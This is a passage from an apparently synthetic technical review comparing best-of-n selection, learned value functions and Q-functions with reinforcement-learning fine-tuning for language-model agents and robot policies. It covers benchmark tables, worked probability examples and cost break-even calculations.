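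For the small version of Octo, most of the simulated improvement came from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 49% to 84%. Average success on the other five tasks rose by about one percentage point. The random-choice control, run on the eggplant task, matched the frozen policy's success rate exactly, so the value function caused the improvement there. A second control, which kept the value function but replaced Octo with random movements, never succeeded because it had no useful movements to choose from.

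For each policy in simulation, Nakamoto and colleagues tried two values of n and three temperatures and reported the best combination. The reported gains are therefore probably larger than a user would get if they had to choose the settings in advance. They also varied n with two value functions, one trained with Cal-QL and one with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from actions in the data.

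| Task and value function | Frozen policy | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant, IQL | 49% | 59% | 47% | 42% | 35% |
| Eggplant, Cal-QL | 49% | 77% | 81% | 84% | 63% |
| Drink can, IQL | 31% | 30% | 37% | 31% | 37% |
| Drink can, Cal-QL | 31% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 36% |

The eggplant results show over-optimisation. With IQL, success falls below that of the frozen policy at n = 30 and keeps falling as n increases. Cal-QL's penalty on unfamiliar actions delays the decline but does not prevent it.

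Hsieh and colleagues used only two candidates. In simulation, their verifier raised the frozen policy's success rate from 78.8% to 82.3%, while random choice gave 77.5%. The 1.3-point gap between the frozen policy and random choice must be chance, and pooling the two gives about 78% over 1,200 episodes. The verifier, tested on 600 episodes, beat this pooled rate by about four points, roughly twice the standard error if the episodes are independent. This is moderate evidence of a small effect. Without a memory of recent steps, the verifier reached 80.3%.

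The verifier raised the median time per decision by 5%, from 0.68 to 0.72 seconds. GPT-5 and GPT-6, prompted to choose between the same kinds of candidates, took 27.7 and 7.4 seconds and did not succeed more often.

On a real robot arm, the gain was much larger, from 67 successes in 150 trials to 101. The success rate rose most for placing a soft toy on a plate, from 64% to 94%. The frozen policy sometimes closed the gripper before reaching the toy, and the verifier seemed to prevent this. The improvement on a drawer task, from 38% to 52%, could be due to chance.

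Choosing between just two candidates can raise the success rate this much because the robot makes many choices in each task. Suppose 2% of the policy's proposals are fatal mistakes and a task takes 40 decisions. The policy alone then succeeds 45% of the time. If the verifier picks the safe proposal in 76% of the cases where exactly one of the two is fatal, success rises to 67%. A modest ability to compare actions would therefore be enough to produce the measured gain. However, the real-robot trials had no control that chose between the candidates at random, so unintended differences between the two sets of trials, such as timing, may have caused part of the gain.

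## Comparisons with policies fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

A fair comparison between selection and reinforcement learning uses the same base model, training data, number of attempts at each task, and access to the true reward when choosing the final output. Many published comparisons give the frozen model n attempts and the trained model only one. This can be useful for practical decisions about resource use, but it doesn't show which method produces the better policy, because the trained model could also make n attempts.

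### Early systems trained on human preferences

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by browsing the web. They first trained the models to imitate human demonstrations. They then used a reward model, trained on human preferences, both to pick the best of 64 answers from the imitation model and to train that model further by reinforcement learning. With the largest model, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the reinforcement-learning model to one from the imitation model 58% of the time. If preferences follow the Elo model, people would prefer the best-of-64 answer to the reinforcement-learning model's answer about 61% of the time.

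The numbers of attempts are unequal in this comparison, but Nakano and colleagues also combined reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Picking the best of many answers from the reinforcement-learning model worked little better than doing the same with the imitation model. They suggest several reasons. One is that the reward model may have been less reliable on the reinforcement-learning model's answers, because it had learned mostly from answers by the imitation model and by best-of-n. Another is that reinforcement learning lowers the policy's entropy, which makes its samples more alike.

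When a model draws several samples per question, a loss of variety can cancel a large gain in single-sample success. Suppose a supervised model answers every question well 30% of the time, and a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning always answers half of the questions well and never the other half. With one sample, the fine-tuned version succeeds 50% of the time and the supervised model 30%. If a perfect judge picks the best of eight samples, the supervised model succeeds 94% of the time and the fine-tuned version still 50%.

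*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) makes the comparison with equal numbers of attempts. Its system, GopherCite, answers questions and quotes a web page as evidence. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The table gives the share of answers that passed both tests.

| Policy and selection | NaturalQuestions (short facts) | ELI5 (explanations) |
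|---|---|---|
| Supervised, single answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, single answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

Reinforcement learning improved scores for single answers by about ten points on both datasets. When answers were selected from several candidates, the supervised model scored higher on NaturalQuestions, while the reinforcement-learning model scored higher on ELI5 for every number of candidates. Either lead could be due to chance, because the test sets had only 115 and 121 questions and each figure has a 90% confidence interval of six to eight points either way.

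Menick and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the NaturalQuestions result: the loss of variety, and the higher proportion of ELI5 questions used in reinforcement learning, which would have tuned the model towards that kind of answer. The second explanation fits both columns of the table, while a loss of variety alone would not predict the lead on ELI5. Some of the variety in GopherCite's candidates also came from outside the policy, because the program cycled through several search results and showed the model one for each sample.

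### Agentic Monte Carlo

The most detailed recent comparison for agents is by Hwang and colleagues, whose method, Agentic Monte Carlo, applies sequential Monte Carlo to a frozen model. To train the value function, they ran the base policy three times on each training task (eight times for TextCraft) and kept only the attempt with the highest reward. Each step of that attempt became a training example, with the reward still to come as its target. This gave about 14,000 examples for WebShop and 22,000 for ScienceWorld, but only 880 for TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, which has just 44 training tasks. Because they discarded the worse attempts, the targets are higher than the base policy's average results.

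The value function was itself a language model, usually with 8 or 11 billion parameters, modified to output a number. Training took two to three hours on two workstation GPUs. During use, the program ran 15 attempts in parallel and resampled them at one or two fixed steps, such as step 6 of at most 10 in WebShop. In tests with five attempts, resampling at fixed steps worked better than resampling each time the effective sample size fell below a threshold. On WebShop, for example, the fixed step scored 0.454, the best threshold 0.435 and ordinary best-of-5 0.385.

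| Task and base policy | One attempt | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo, n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| ScienceWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
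| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

The OpenAI models ran without their built-in reasoning, so these scores understate what they can do.

The last two columns both give the score of the best of 15 attempts, chosen by the environment's true reward. This selection accounts for most of the improvement. Averaged over the nine rows, going from one attempt to the best of 15 adds 0.32, and the value function adds a further 0.07. Choosing by true reward makes selection accuracy 100%, so the value function can help only by raising candidate recall, the chance that at least one of the 15 attempts succeeds.

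A real user often lacks such a judge. WebShop's reward compares the purchased product with a target that would be unknown in a real shop. An attempt also normally ends with a purchase, so making 15 attempts there would mean buying up to 15 products. Without the true reward, the program can return the attempt with the largest weight, but these scores do not measure how well that works.

Hwang and colleagues isolated the effect of training the value function by keeping the same procedure but using an untrained language model to estimate the values. The average score was then slightly below that of best-of-15. The learned values also improved the five best attempts on average, not just the single best. With the Llama policies, this average rose from 0.202 to 0.371 on WebShop, from 0.183 to 0.226 on ScienceWorld and from 0.215 to 0.462 on TextCraft.

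#### The reversal on TextCraft

The value function lowered GPT-5.1's score on TextCraft from 0.889 to 0.790. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 was already so good at the game that its short, confident attempts gave the value function too little variety to learn from. They also suspect that resampling then deleted attempts that would have succeeded.

Resampling can lower the chance that a set of attempts contains a success, even when the values are exact. Suppose one of two attempts is certain to succeed and the other to fail. Without resampling, best-of-2 with a perfect judge always returns a success. With resampling at β = 1, each draw picks the good attempt with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, so both draws are copies of the bad attempt 7% of the time. Resampling therefore raises the average quality of the set from 50% to 73% but lowers the chance that it contains a success from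 100% to 93%. It is most useful when no attempt is yet likely to succeed, and poorly suited to a strong base policy on an easy task.

The reversal is also small in absolute terms. Nearly all the TextCraft scores are multiples of 1/81, which suggests that 27 test tasks were each run three times. If so, the difference is fewer than three tasks per run.

### The comparison with GRPO

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Hwang and colleagues first compared Agentic Monte Carlo with GRPO scores that Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) published in *AgentGym-RL*. On ScienceWorld, GRPO had raised Qwen-2.5-3B from 1.0% to 22.5% and Qwen-2.5-7B from 1.5% to 50.5%. Agentic Monte Carlo exceeded 22.5% using Qwen-2.5-3B and 25 attempts. With GPT-5.1 as the base policy and five attempts, it scored 51.8%,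 which is above 50.5% by less than one standard error.

Neither comparison is fair by the standard above. The GRPO scores appear to come from one attempt per task, while Agentic Monte Carlo had 5 or 25 attempts and used the true reward to choose among them. When resampling, it also used the points that ScienceWorld awards for partial progress. The base models also differ in the second comparison.

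In a better test, described in an appendix to the same paper, Hwang and colleagues trained their own GRPO models and also gave them several attempts. The costs are in US dollars at cloud rental prices, and the inference costs are for running the evaluation.

| Policy | Method | Attempts | Score | Training cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GRPO | 1 | 0.182 | 395 | 5 |
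| Qwen-2.5-3B | GRPO | 5 | 0.185 | 395 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GRPO | 20 | 0.187 | 395 | 50 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Agentic Monte Carlo | 5 | 0.133 | 148 | 47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Agentic Monte Carlo | 20 | 0.216 | 148 | 211 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GRPO | 1 | 0.183 | 703 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GRPO | 20 | 0.194 | 703 | 232 |
| GPT-5.1 | Agentic Monte Carlo | 5 | 0.518 | 138 | 58 |

With the same base model, GRPO scores higher with five attempts and Agentic Monte Carlo scores higher with 20. Choosing the best of 20 attempts by true reward raises the GRPO model's score by only half a point. This is an extreme form of the loss of variety that the GopherCite and WebGPT researchers suspected. The 3-billion-parameter model apparently did each task the same way every time, so extra attempts rarely changed the outcome.

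GRPO scored 0.183 with the 7-billion-parameter model, far below the published 0.505. Hwang and colleagues report that the *AgentGym-RL* code let 30% of the test tasks leak into training, and they removed those tasks. The leak may not explain the whole difference, because they trained for only two epochs (passes through the training tasks) and a longer run might have scored higher. Because of the leak, the published scores are a doubtful standard for comparison, and so is a weakly trained GRPO model.

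The last row of the table shows the strongest practical argument for selection. Nobody outside OpenAI can run GRPO on GPT-5.1's weights, but selection needs only samples. Five attempts by GPT-5.1 scored far higher than any number of attempts by the small trained models. This reflects the strength of the base model more than the difference between the two methods, but the comparison is still relevant to a user who must choose between a strong model they can only sample from and a weak one they can train.

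### Why a good selector can be a poor teacher

A developer who has a reward model can use it to select outputs or to train the policy. The better reward model for one purpose is not always the better one for the other, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly is optimal for it, even if the scores are almost identical. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO also use the size of the differences, so the training signal is weak if the policy's usual outputs all get nearly the same score.

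Suppose a policy gives a good answer 49.5% of the time, a mediocre one 49.5% of the time and a terrible one 1% of the time. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and −1. A second scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, wrongly ranking the terrible answer above the mediocre one. Under the REINFORCE formula, the gap between the good and mediocre answers' logits initially grows 100 times as fast with the second model. For best-of-n, the first model is at least as good at every n, because the second selects a terrible answer over a mediocre one when no good one is sampled.

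Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over outputs drawn from the policy. They prove that as this variance falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for any reward, including the true one, and for any policy that chooses tokens the way language models do, but it assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

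They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models. A large reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Another ranked outputs exactly as ArmoRM did, but they had compressed its scores so that different outputs received similar rewards. The remaining models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, but their rewards had three to six times the variance. All the reward models were normalised to a common scale. Over six epochs, training on the compressed but perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For roughly the first two epochs, training on some inaccurate models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

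The advantage of the less accurate reward models did not last. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained with them levelled off sooner and could fall because of over-optimisation. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less divergence from the initial policy. After one epoch, an average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94, although this result rests on only a handful of reward models.

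The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate the outputs of one language model well and give nearly equal scores to those of another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. This may help explain why scores on RewardBench 2 predicted success at best-of-n much better than success at reinforcement learning. Reweighting with a fixed β falls between these two uses. Like reinforcement learning, it is sensitive to the size of the score differences, because it weights outputs by exp(Q/β). But if the scores are compressed, lowering β restores their effect with little computation, while a training run that has barely changed the policy has already used its compute budget.

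### Whether training finds solutions that sampling cannot

Whether a good enough selector could match training by drawing more samples depends partly on the dispute described earlier, over whether reinforcement learning teaches new solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started that dispute by comparing pass@n for trained models and their base models.

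They tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models were better at small n, but the base models overtook them when n reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at n = 128. On a harder benchmark, a trained model began nearly 30 points ahead but eventually lost its lead.

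Lucky guesses could inflate pass@n in mathematics, where a program checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also overtook the trained ones on coding problems, where guessing is not a serious concern because a solution must pass all its tests.

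A higher pass@n is useful only to someone who can pick out the correct samples. For example, a hypothetical base model might solve 25% of problems with one sample and 75% with 128, while a trained model solves 45% and 66%. A selector that captures 36% of the gain from extra samples, as Q-probe did on two benchmarks, would bring the base model to 43% and the trained model to 53%. The base model would do better only if the selector captured more than about 69% of the gain. Reinforcement learning may therefore be the better choice for most users even though the two pass@n curves cross.

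Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time. They suggest that longer training or many-step interaction with an environment might extend the range of problems a model can solve, and they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend it.

Follow-up papers soon tested both suggestions. ProRL (NVIDIA, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. Xi and colleagues compared trained and untrained models as agents, with 64 attempts per task. The trained model still led by 5.5% on a web-search task and 7% on ScienceWorld.

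The agent result supports both sides. With one attempt, training had raised the ScienceWorld score by about 49 points, so 64 attempts by the untrained model closed most of the gap. A model that succeeds at every task with probability 0.015 per attempt would solve 62% of tasks within 64 attempts, and the curves might have crossed with more attempts. The leaked test tasks could also account for some of the trained model's remaining lead.

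Gains and losses on individual problems can cancel out in pass@n. To count them, *Flat-RLVR* (2026) draws 256 samples per problem from both models and sorts problems into four groups: solved by both, newly solved, forgotten, and solved by neither.

Problems can fall into the middle two groups by chance alone. If a problem has a success probability of 0.003 both before and after training, each set of 256 samples has a 54% chance of containing a correct answer. About 25% of such problems will count as newly solved and another 25% as forgotten. Drawing a second set of samples from the base model and counting the problems solved only in the second set would show how much of the effect is noise.

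This evidence and the earlier results on training that focuses on unsolved problems or adds a teacher's guidance suggest that the training method, as well as the base policy, affects whether selection can match the fine-tuned policy.

### Training the model to imitate selected outputs

Selection can also supply data for fine-tuning. Rejection fine-tuning samples several outputs for each prompt, keeps the good ones and trains the model to imitate them. GopherCite's supervised model is an early example. Menick and colleagues had the base model write tens of thousands of answers, asked people to rate them, and trained on about 5,000 that passed. The "supervised" policy in their comparison was therefore already trained on outputs selected using human ratings.

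BOND, which Sessa and others at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, trains a model to reproduce the distribution of best-of-n outputs, so that one sample is as good as the best of n. The training can proceed in stages, with each stage imitating the best of two samples from the previous model. If a single sample scores no higher than some level with probability F, the best of two does so with probability F². After one exact round, this probability is F² for a single sample from the new model and F⁴ for the best of two. Six exact rounds therefore give the distribution of best-of-64, with only two samples per prompt in each round.

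Digi-Q, which Bai and others introduced in 2025, trains agents that operate phones in a similar way. A Q function learned from recorded episodes ranks several actions that the current policy proposes, and the policy learns to imitate the highest-ranked one. This avoids trying the proposed actions on a real phone during training.

Imitation transfers the scorer's mistakes along with its good choices. It also weakens the n-fold limit on harm described earlier, because the limit multiplies with each round of training. If the model is trained imperfectly, the limit may not hold. A developer who drops the scorer after training also can't use it to reject bad answers. Menick and colleagues used their reward model to decline questions when even the best candidate scored poorly. Answering only 70% of NaturalQuestions raised GopherCite's share of plausible and supported answers from 80% to over 90%.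 The reward model's scores were a better guide to when to decline than the policy's own probabilities.

### When training costs less than sampling

A developer pays for training once but for selection on every request. If the two methods give equally good outputs, training becomes cheaper after

(extra cost of training) / (extra cost of selection per request)

requests. Let the cost of generating one response be 1, and ignore the cost of scoring. Selection among n candidates then costs n − 1 more per request than a single sample. Suppose a developer distils best-of-16 into the model using 10,000 prompts. Generating the candidates costs 160,000. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so three passes over the selected responses cost another 90,000. The total of 250,000, divided by 15, gives about 16,700 requests. A popular product receives that many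 very quickly, while a research group running a few experiments may never reach it.

Online reinforcement learning usually needs many more samples than this, so its break-even point is later. But the costs that Hwang and colleagues report put it early in one case. With Qwen-2.5-3B, GRPO cost $248 more to train than the value function. Running the evaluation cost $205 more with 20 attempts by Agentic Monte Carlo than with one attempt by the GRPO model. GRPO therefore becomes cheaper overall after only 1.2 times as many tasks as the evaluation contained, although its score is three points lower.

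With 20 attempts, Agentic Monte Carlo costs $358 in total for the single evaluation, compared with $401 for GRPO, so it does save money at that amount of use, but would not with much more. With five attempts, the break-even point is about six times the size of the evaluation, but Agentic Monte Carlo then scores lower than GRPO.

Several things can move the break-even point. A scorer as large as the base policy increases the compute needed for selection. Developers who replace their model every few months have to repeat fine-tuning, while a value function may partly carry over to the new model. On ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.616 with best-of-15, 0.645 with a value function trained only on Llama-3.1-8B's attempts, and 0.673 with one trained on its own attempts. Developers can also use a fixed amount of compute per request to run a larger model instead of drawing more samples. Nakano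 and colleagues found that the most compute-efficient number of samples was 4 for a model of 760 million parameters, 16 for one of 13 billion and 64 for one of 175 billion.

### Selection in released models

Developers have published more detail about using selection to make training data than about using it in their products. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes sampling several outputs per prompt, typically 10 to 30, choosing the best with a reward model and fine-tuning on the result. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 lists an improved version of BOND among the model's training methods. Users of these models therefore get some of the benefit of selection from a single sample.

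When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it included "high compute" results on SWE-bench Verified. For these, it sampled several attempts at each software issue, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Sonnet 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2%, on top of any gain from reinforcement learning. The announcement did not give the number of attempts, the score a perfect judge would have reached, or the separate effect of the tests, so the scoring model's contribution is unknown.

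## Tests of whether the candidate set or the selector is the limit

An experimenter can test whether an agent lacks good candidates or chooses badly among them by changing either the proposer or the selector and keeping the other fixed. Programs and mathematics problems allow a simpler method, because an automatic check can grade every candidate. Li and colleagues could measure Q-probe's gap to pass@48 this way. But there is no automatic check for which of three clicks on a web page is right, and following each one to the end of the task is slow and may have real effects.

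### A web agent with three proposals per step

The agent in *Best-of-Q*, from January 2026, carries out tasks on live websites, such as finding a flight or a recipe. Each step works as follows:

1. A frozen vision-language model looks at the screenshot, the task and the earlier actions, and lists three possible next actions with a reason for each.
2. Another frozen model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, turns the situation, the task and each proposed action into embeddings.
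3. A Q-function with about 11 million parameters scores each action from these embeddings, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

The model generates all three proposals in a single response, so they are not independent samples. The prompt calls for different kinds of action where more than one makes sense, and the model usually lists its top choice first.

To collect the first training data, the researchers had the agent choose its favourite proposal half of the time and one of the others otherwise. They trained a Q-function on these episodes, used it to choose actions in new episodes, added those to the data and trained again. After several rounds they had about 300,000 steps. The reward was 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise.

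The training method, implicit Q-learning, fits two networks, Q and V. Q learns by temporal differences, as described earlier, from the V of the next situation. V learns from the Q values of recorded actions, and for GPT-4.1's data, an estimate that is too low counts four times as much as one that is too high. If half of the recorded actions in a situation have a Q of 1 and the other half have a Q of 0, V settles at 0.8, above the average of 0.5. An estimate between the average and the maximum suits an agent that will keep choosing among a few candidates. The same weighting made the Q values too optimistic for the two Qwen models, whose data contained more failures, so the researchers chose a less uneven one.

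They tested the agent on 590 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark, which cover 15 websites, and averaged three runs.

| Proposer | One action, no selector | Random pick of three | Q-function's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

A random pick from a list can do worse than a single action, unlike a random pick from independent samples, because the prompt makes the model list alternatives to the action it would otherwise choose. For the two larger models, the random pick scored more than ten points lower than the single action. Choosing with the Q-function scored 15 to 18 points higher than the random pick for every proposer, but for the larger models more than half of that gain only offset the loss from listing weaker actions.

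With the Q-function, the two Qwen models solved about as many tasks in one attempt as they did in two attempts without it, where a task counted as solved if either attempt worked.

The training episodes seem to come from the benchmark's own tasks, with about 26 attempts at each for the 7B model, so the main results may overstate how well the method works on new tasks. In a separate test, a Q-function trained only on two other flight-booking sites and a cruise site raised the 7B model's success rate on Google Flights from 26.2% to 42.7%, compared with 48.3% for a Q-function trained on Google Flights itself. About three quarters of the gain carried over, although each success rate has a margin of error of about six points.

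#### The comparison with a fine-tuned agent

The researchers lacked the computing power to fine-tune the 7B model on their own data, so they compared their agent with Holo1-7B, a web agent their company had built by fine-tuning the same Qwen model. Holo1-7B succeeded on 59.2% of the tasks, 3.5 percentage points more than the 7B model with the Q-function.

*Best-of-Q* describes the comparison with Holo1-7B as a proxy, not a direct baseline. Holo1 had the advantage in training data, since it used about 1.5 million successful trajectories and partly imitated a larger model, while the Q-function learned from far fewer episodes of mixed quality. But the *Best-of-Q* agent also uses some fine-tuning. When an action needs exact screen coordinates, it calls Holo1.5-7B, a model fine-tuned to locate elements on web pages. Holo1-7B also had no Q-function, so the comparison doesn't show how well a fine-tuned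 proposer and a selector would perform together.

### The same proposals with different selectors

*Best-of-Q* also replaced the selector and kept the proposer. In some runs the new selector was a prompted model that read the situation and picked one of the three actions, and in others it was a Q-function trained on a different proposer's episodes.

| Selector | 7B model's proposals | 72B model's proposals |
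|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 40.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 44.6% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompted | 52.2% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 54.3% | 73.6% |
| Q-function from GPT-4.1's episodes | 43.1% | 69.5% |
| Q-function from the 72B model's episodes | 45.6% | 76.6% |
| Q-function from the 7B model's episodes | 55.7% | 71.3% |

GPT-4.1 solves 82.4% of the tasks when it writes its own actions, but only 54.3% when it chooses from actions proposed by the 7B model. This is the paper's best evidence that the 7B model's proposals limit the agent. GPT-4.1 may be worse at judging listed actions than at writing its own, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points. Picking at random from GPT-4.1's lists solves 72.1% of the tasks, far more than the best selector solves with the 7B model's lists.

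The selector matters too. With the 7B model's proposals, a Q-function trained on GPT-4.1's episodes did barely better than a random pick, while one trained on the 7B model's own episodes gained 15 points. A selector also needs some successful episodes to learn from. CAPTCHAs (tests that keep out automated visitors) blocked access to the Cambridge Dictionary site, so the 72B model's training data had no successful episodes from that site. There, the Q-function lowered the 72B model's success rate from 36.1% to 26.4%, about the same as a random pick.

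Replacing the Qwen2.5-VL-3B embedding model with either of two 7B models changed success by less than a point. The researchers take this as evidence that the proposals are the limit, but a shortage of training episodes would have the same effect.

### One failed flight search, step by step

To measure the two causes of failure directly, the researchers examined one task: finding flights from Chicago to London on 20 December, returning on 23 December. The agent always failed this task with the 7B model and always succeeded with GPT-4.1. The researchers took GPT-4.1's successful run as the reference, then used GPT-4.1 to check whether the 7B model's three proposals at each step included the reference action.

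In about 50% of steps, the proposed actions did not include the reference action. In 36.2%, the reference action was on the list but the Q-function chose another, and in 13.6% the Q-function chose the reference action. The researchers conclude that the proposals were the main bottleneck, because missing actions were more common than selection errors.

The same figures show a weak selector. The proposals included the reference action in 49.8% of steps (candidate recall), and the selector chose it in 13.6%, so selection accuracy was 13.6/49.8, or about 27%. If one of the three proposals matches the reference, a random pick finds it 33% of the time. By this measure, the selector was the larger problem on this task, because a perfect selector would have raised the share of steps with the reference action from 13.6% to 49.8%, while perfect proposals with the same selection accuracy would have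 raised it only to about 27%.

Neither conclusion is safe, however, because the analysis covers only one task and one reference path. An agent can fill in a flight search in many sensible orders, but the check counts a sensible action off the reference path as a miss. It also compares stated reasons, so it could reject the right click if the model gave a different reason. GPT-4.1 needed only four steps, while a typical failed run by the 7B model lasted 30 and included repeated clicks on the same date field. After an agent makes a mistake, the reference run no longer shows what it should do next. The researchers also picked a task that the 7B model always fails, which makes a low selection accuracy more likely.

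They also plotted the scores from one run by each model. GPT-4.1's actions scored above 0.9 throughout, while the scores in the 7B model's run started at 0.12 to 0.14 and fell towards zero. The researchers interpret the low scores as a sign of poor proposals. But a Q value estimates the chance of finishing the task, and the 7B model never finished this one, so a Q-function trained on its episodes could give low scores to every action, including a correct one.

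A more informative test would add GPT-4.1's action to the 7B model's candidates on many different tasks. If the Q-function then picked the added action and success rose, the candidate set would be the limit. If it kept choosing other actions, the selector would be the limit.

### Why longer lists did not help

If performance is limited by how often the candidate list includes a good action, longer lists should help. *Best-of-Q* tested lists of five and eight actions from the 7B model, using Q-functions trained on episodes with lists of three or five.

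| Actions per list | Q-function trained with lists of three | Q-function trained with lists of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.7% | 53.1% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| 8 | 54.5% | 52.1% |

These figures have margins of error of about one point, so they show no benefit and no clear harm from longer lists. Longer lists did make the agent take more steps. With the first Q-function, it averaged 9.7 steps per successful task when given three proposals and 13.4 when given eight.

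The researchers offer two explanations. Longer lists may contain actions unlike those in the training data, which the Q-function scores inaccurately. The model may also run out of good actions to propose and fill the list with ones such as refreshing the page or starting again. If unfamiliar actions were the main problem, training with lists of five should have made lists of five worthwhile. It did not, so the results fit the second explanation slightly better.

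#### Five proposals in place of fifty actions

Text games allow a cleaner test, because every proposer can use the same list of valid actions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses ALFWorld, where up to 50 actions can be valid at once. A frozen Qwen-1.5-7B writes five suggestions in free text, and a simple rule converts each into a valid action. A small network on frozen BERT embeddings estimates the Q values, and the program chooses an action by using them to reweight the suggestions, with β = 0.01.

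The five proposals also limit which actions are considered in training. In ordinary Q-learning, the target for an action depends on the best next action among all valid actions. Yan and colleagues use the best of the five proposals, so an overestimated action that the language model would never suggest cannot distort the targets.

This reduced the data needed for training. In a game about preparing a salad, an ordinary offline method failed to learn to deliver the dish from about 12,000 recorded steps but succeeded with about 24,000. With proposals from a 14B model, the same method needed about 1,000.

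They then kept the Q-function fixed and changed both the proposer and n. The Q-function had been trained on the 7B model's proposals with n = 5. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld tasks used in that training.

| Proposer | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-4B | 0% | 35% | 46% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 19% | 62% | 77% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 62% | 73% | 69% |
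| Qwen-1.5-14B | 19% | 65% | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 35% | 77% | 81% | 73% |

With every proposer, success rose up to n = 10 and fell at n = 15. Yan and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more likely to include the best action, but also adds combinations of situation and action that the Q-function was not trained on. The IQL value function for robot arms, described earlier, showed a similar decline.

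The evidence for this explanation is limited. Each figure comes from only about 25 tasks, so its standard error is up to ten points, and all five rows share the same tasks and Q-function. A second Q-function, trained offline, produced the same fall from n = 10 to n = 15 with four of the five proposers. But neither Q-function produced a consistent fall on tasks outside the training set, even though unfamiliar actions should be at least as common there.

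The proposer's effect is easier to see. With n = 5 and the same Q-function, replacing the 4B model with the 32B model raised success from 35% to 77%. A model's success without a selector was a poor guide to its usefulness as a proposer. Alone, Llama-3-8B solved 4% of tasks and Qwen-1.5-7B solved 19%, but with the Q-function Llama-3-8B matched Qwen-1.5-7B. Llama-3-8B's five suggestions evidently included useful actions, even though a single suggestion was rarely enough to finish a task.

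The ALFWorld Q-function worked with unfamiliar proposers, whereas the Q-functions for web agents lost much of their benefit with them. The form of the actions may explain the difference. In ALFWorld, every proposer's text ends up as a command from the same valid set. The web agent's actions include free-text reasons, which differ from model to model and may affect the embeddings.

### Rewriting an action after a critique

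*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (December 2025, later revised) states that sampling actions and reweighting them, as Q-probe does, explores too few of the possible actions with a practical number of samples.

Its alternative is to improve one action instead of choosing among several. The language model first proposes an action. The same model, given a different prompt, then predicts in words what will happen next and explains whether a better action exists. Given a third prompt, it rewrites the action using this critique.

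In one example from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests, a customer wants to make "a couple of exchanges", but the rules allow only one change to an order. The agent proposes to exchange the first item immediately. The critique predicts that the next exchange will then fail, so the agent revises its action and asks the customer whether anything else needs changing. If the agent would ask this question unprompted only once in 500 samples, eight samples would include it 1.6% of the time, while a correct critique can lead to it after one sample.

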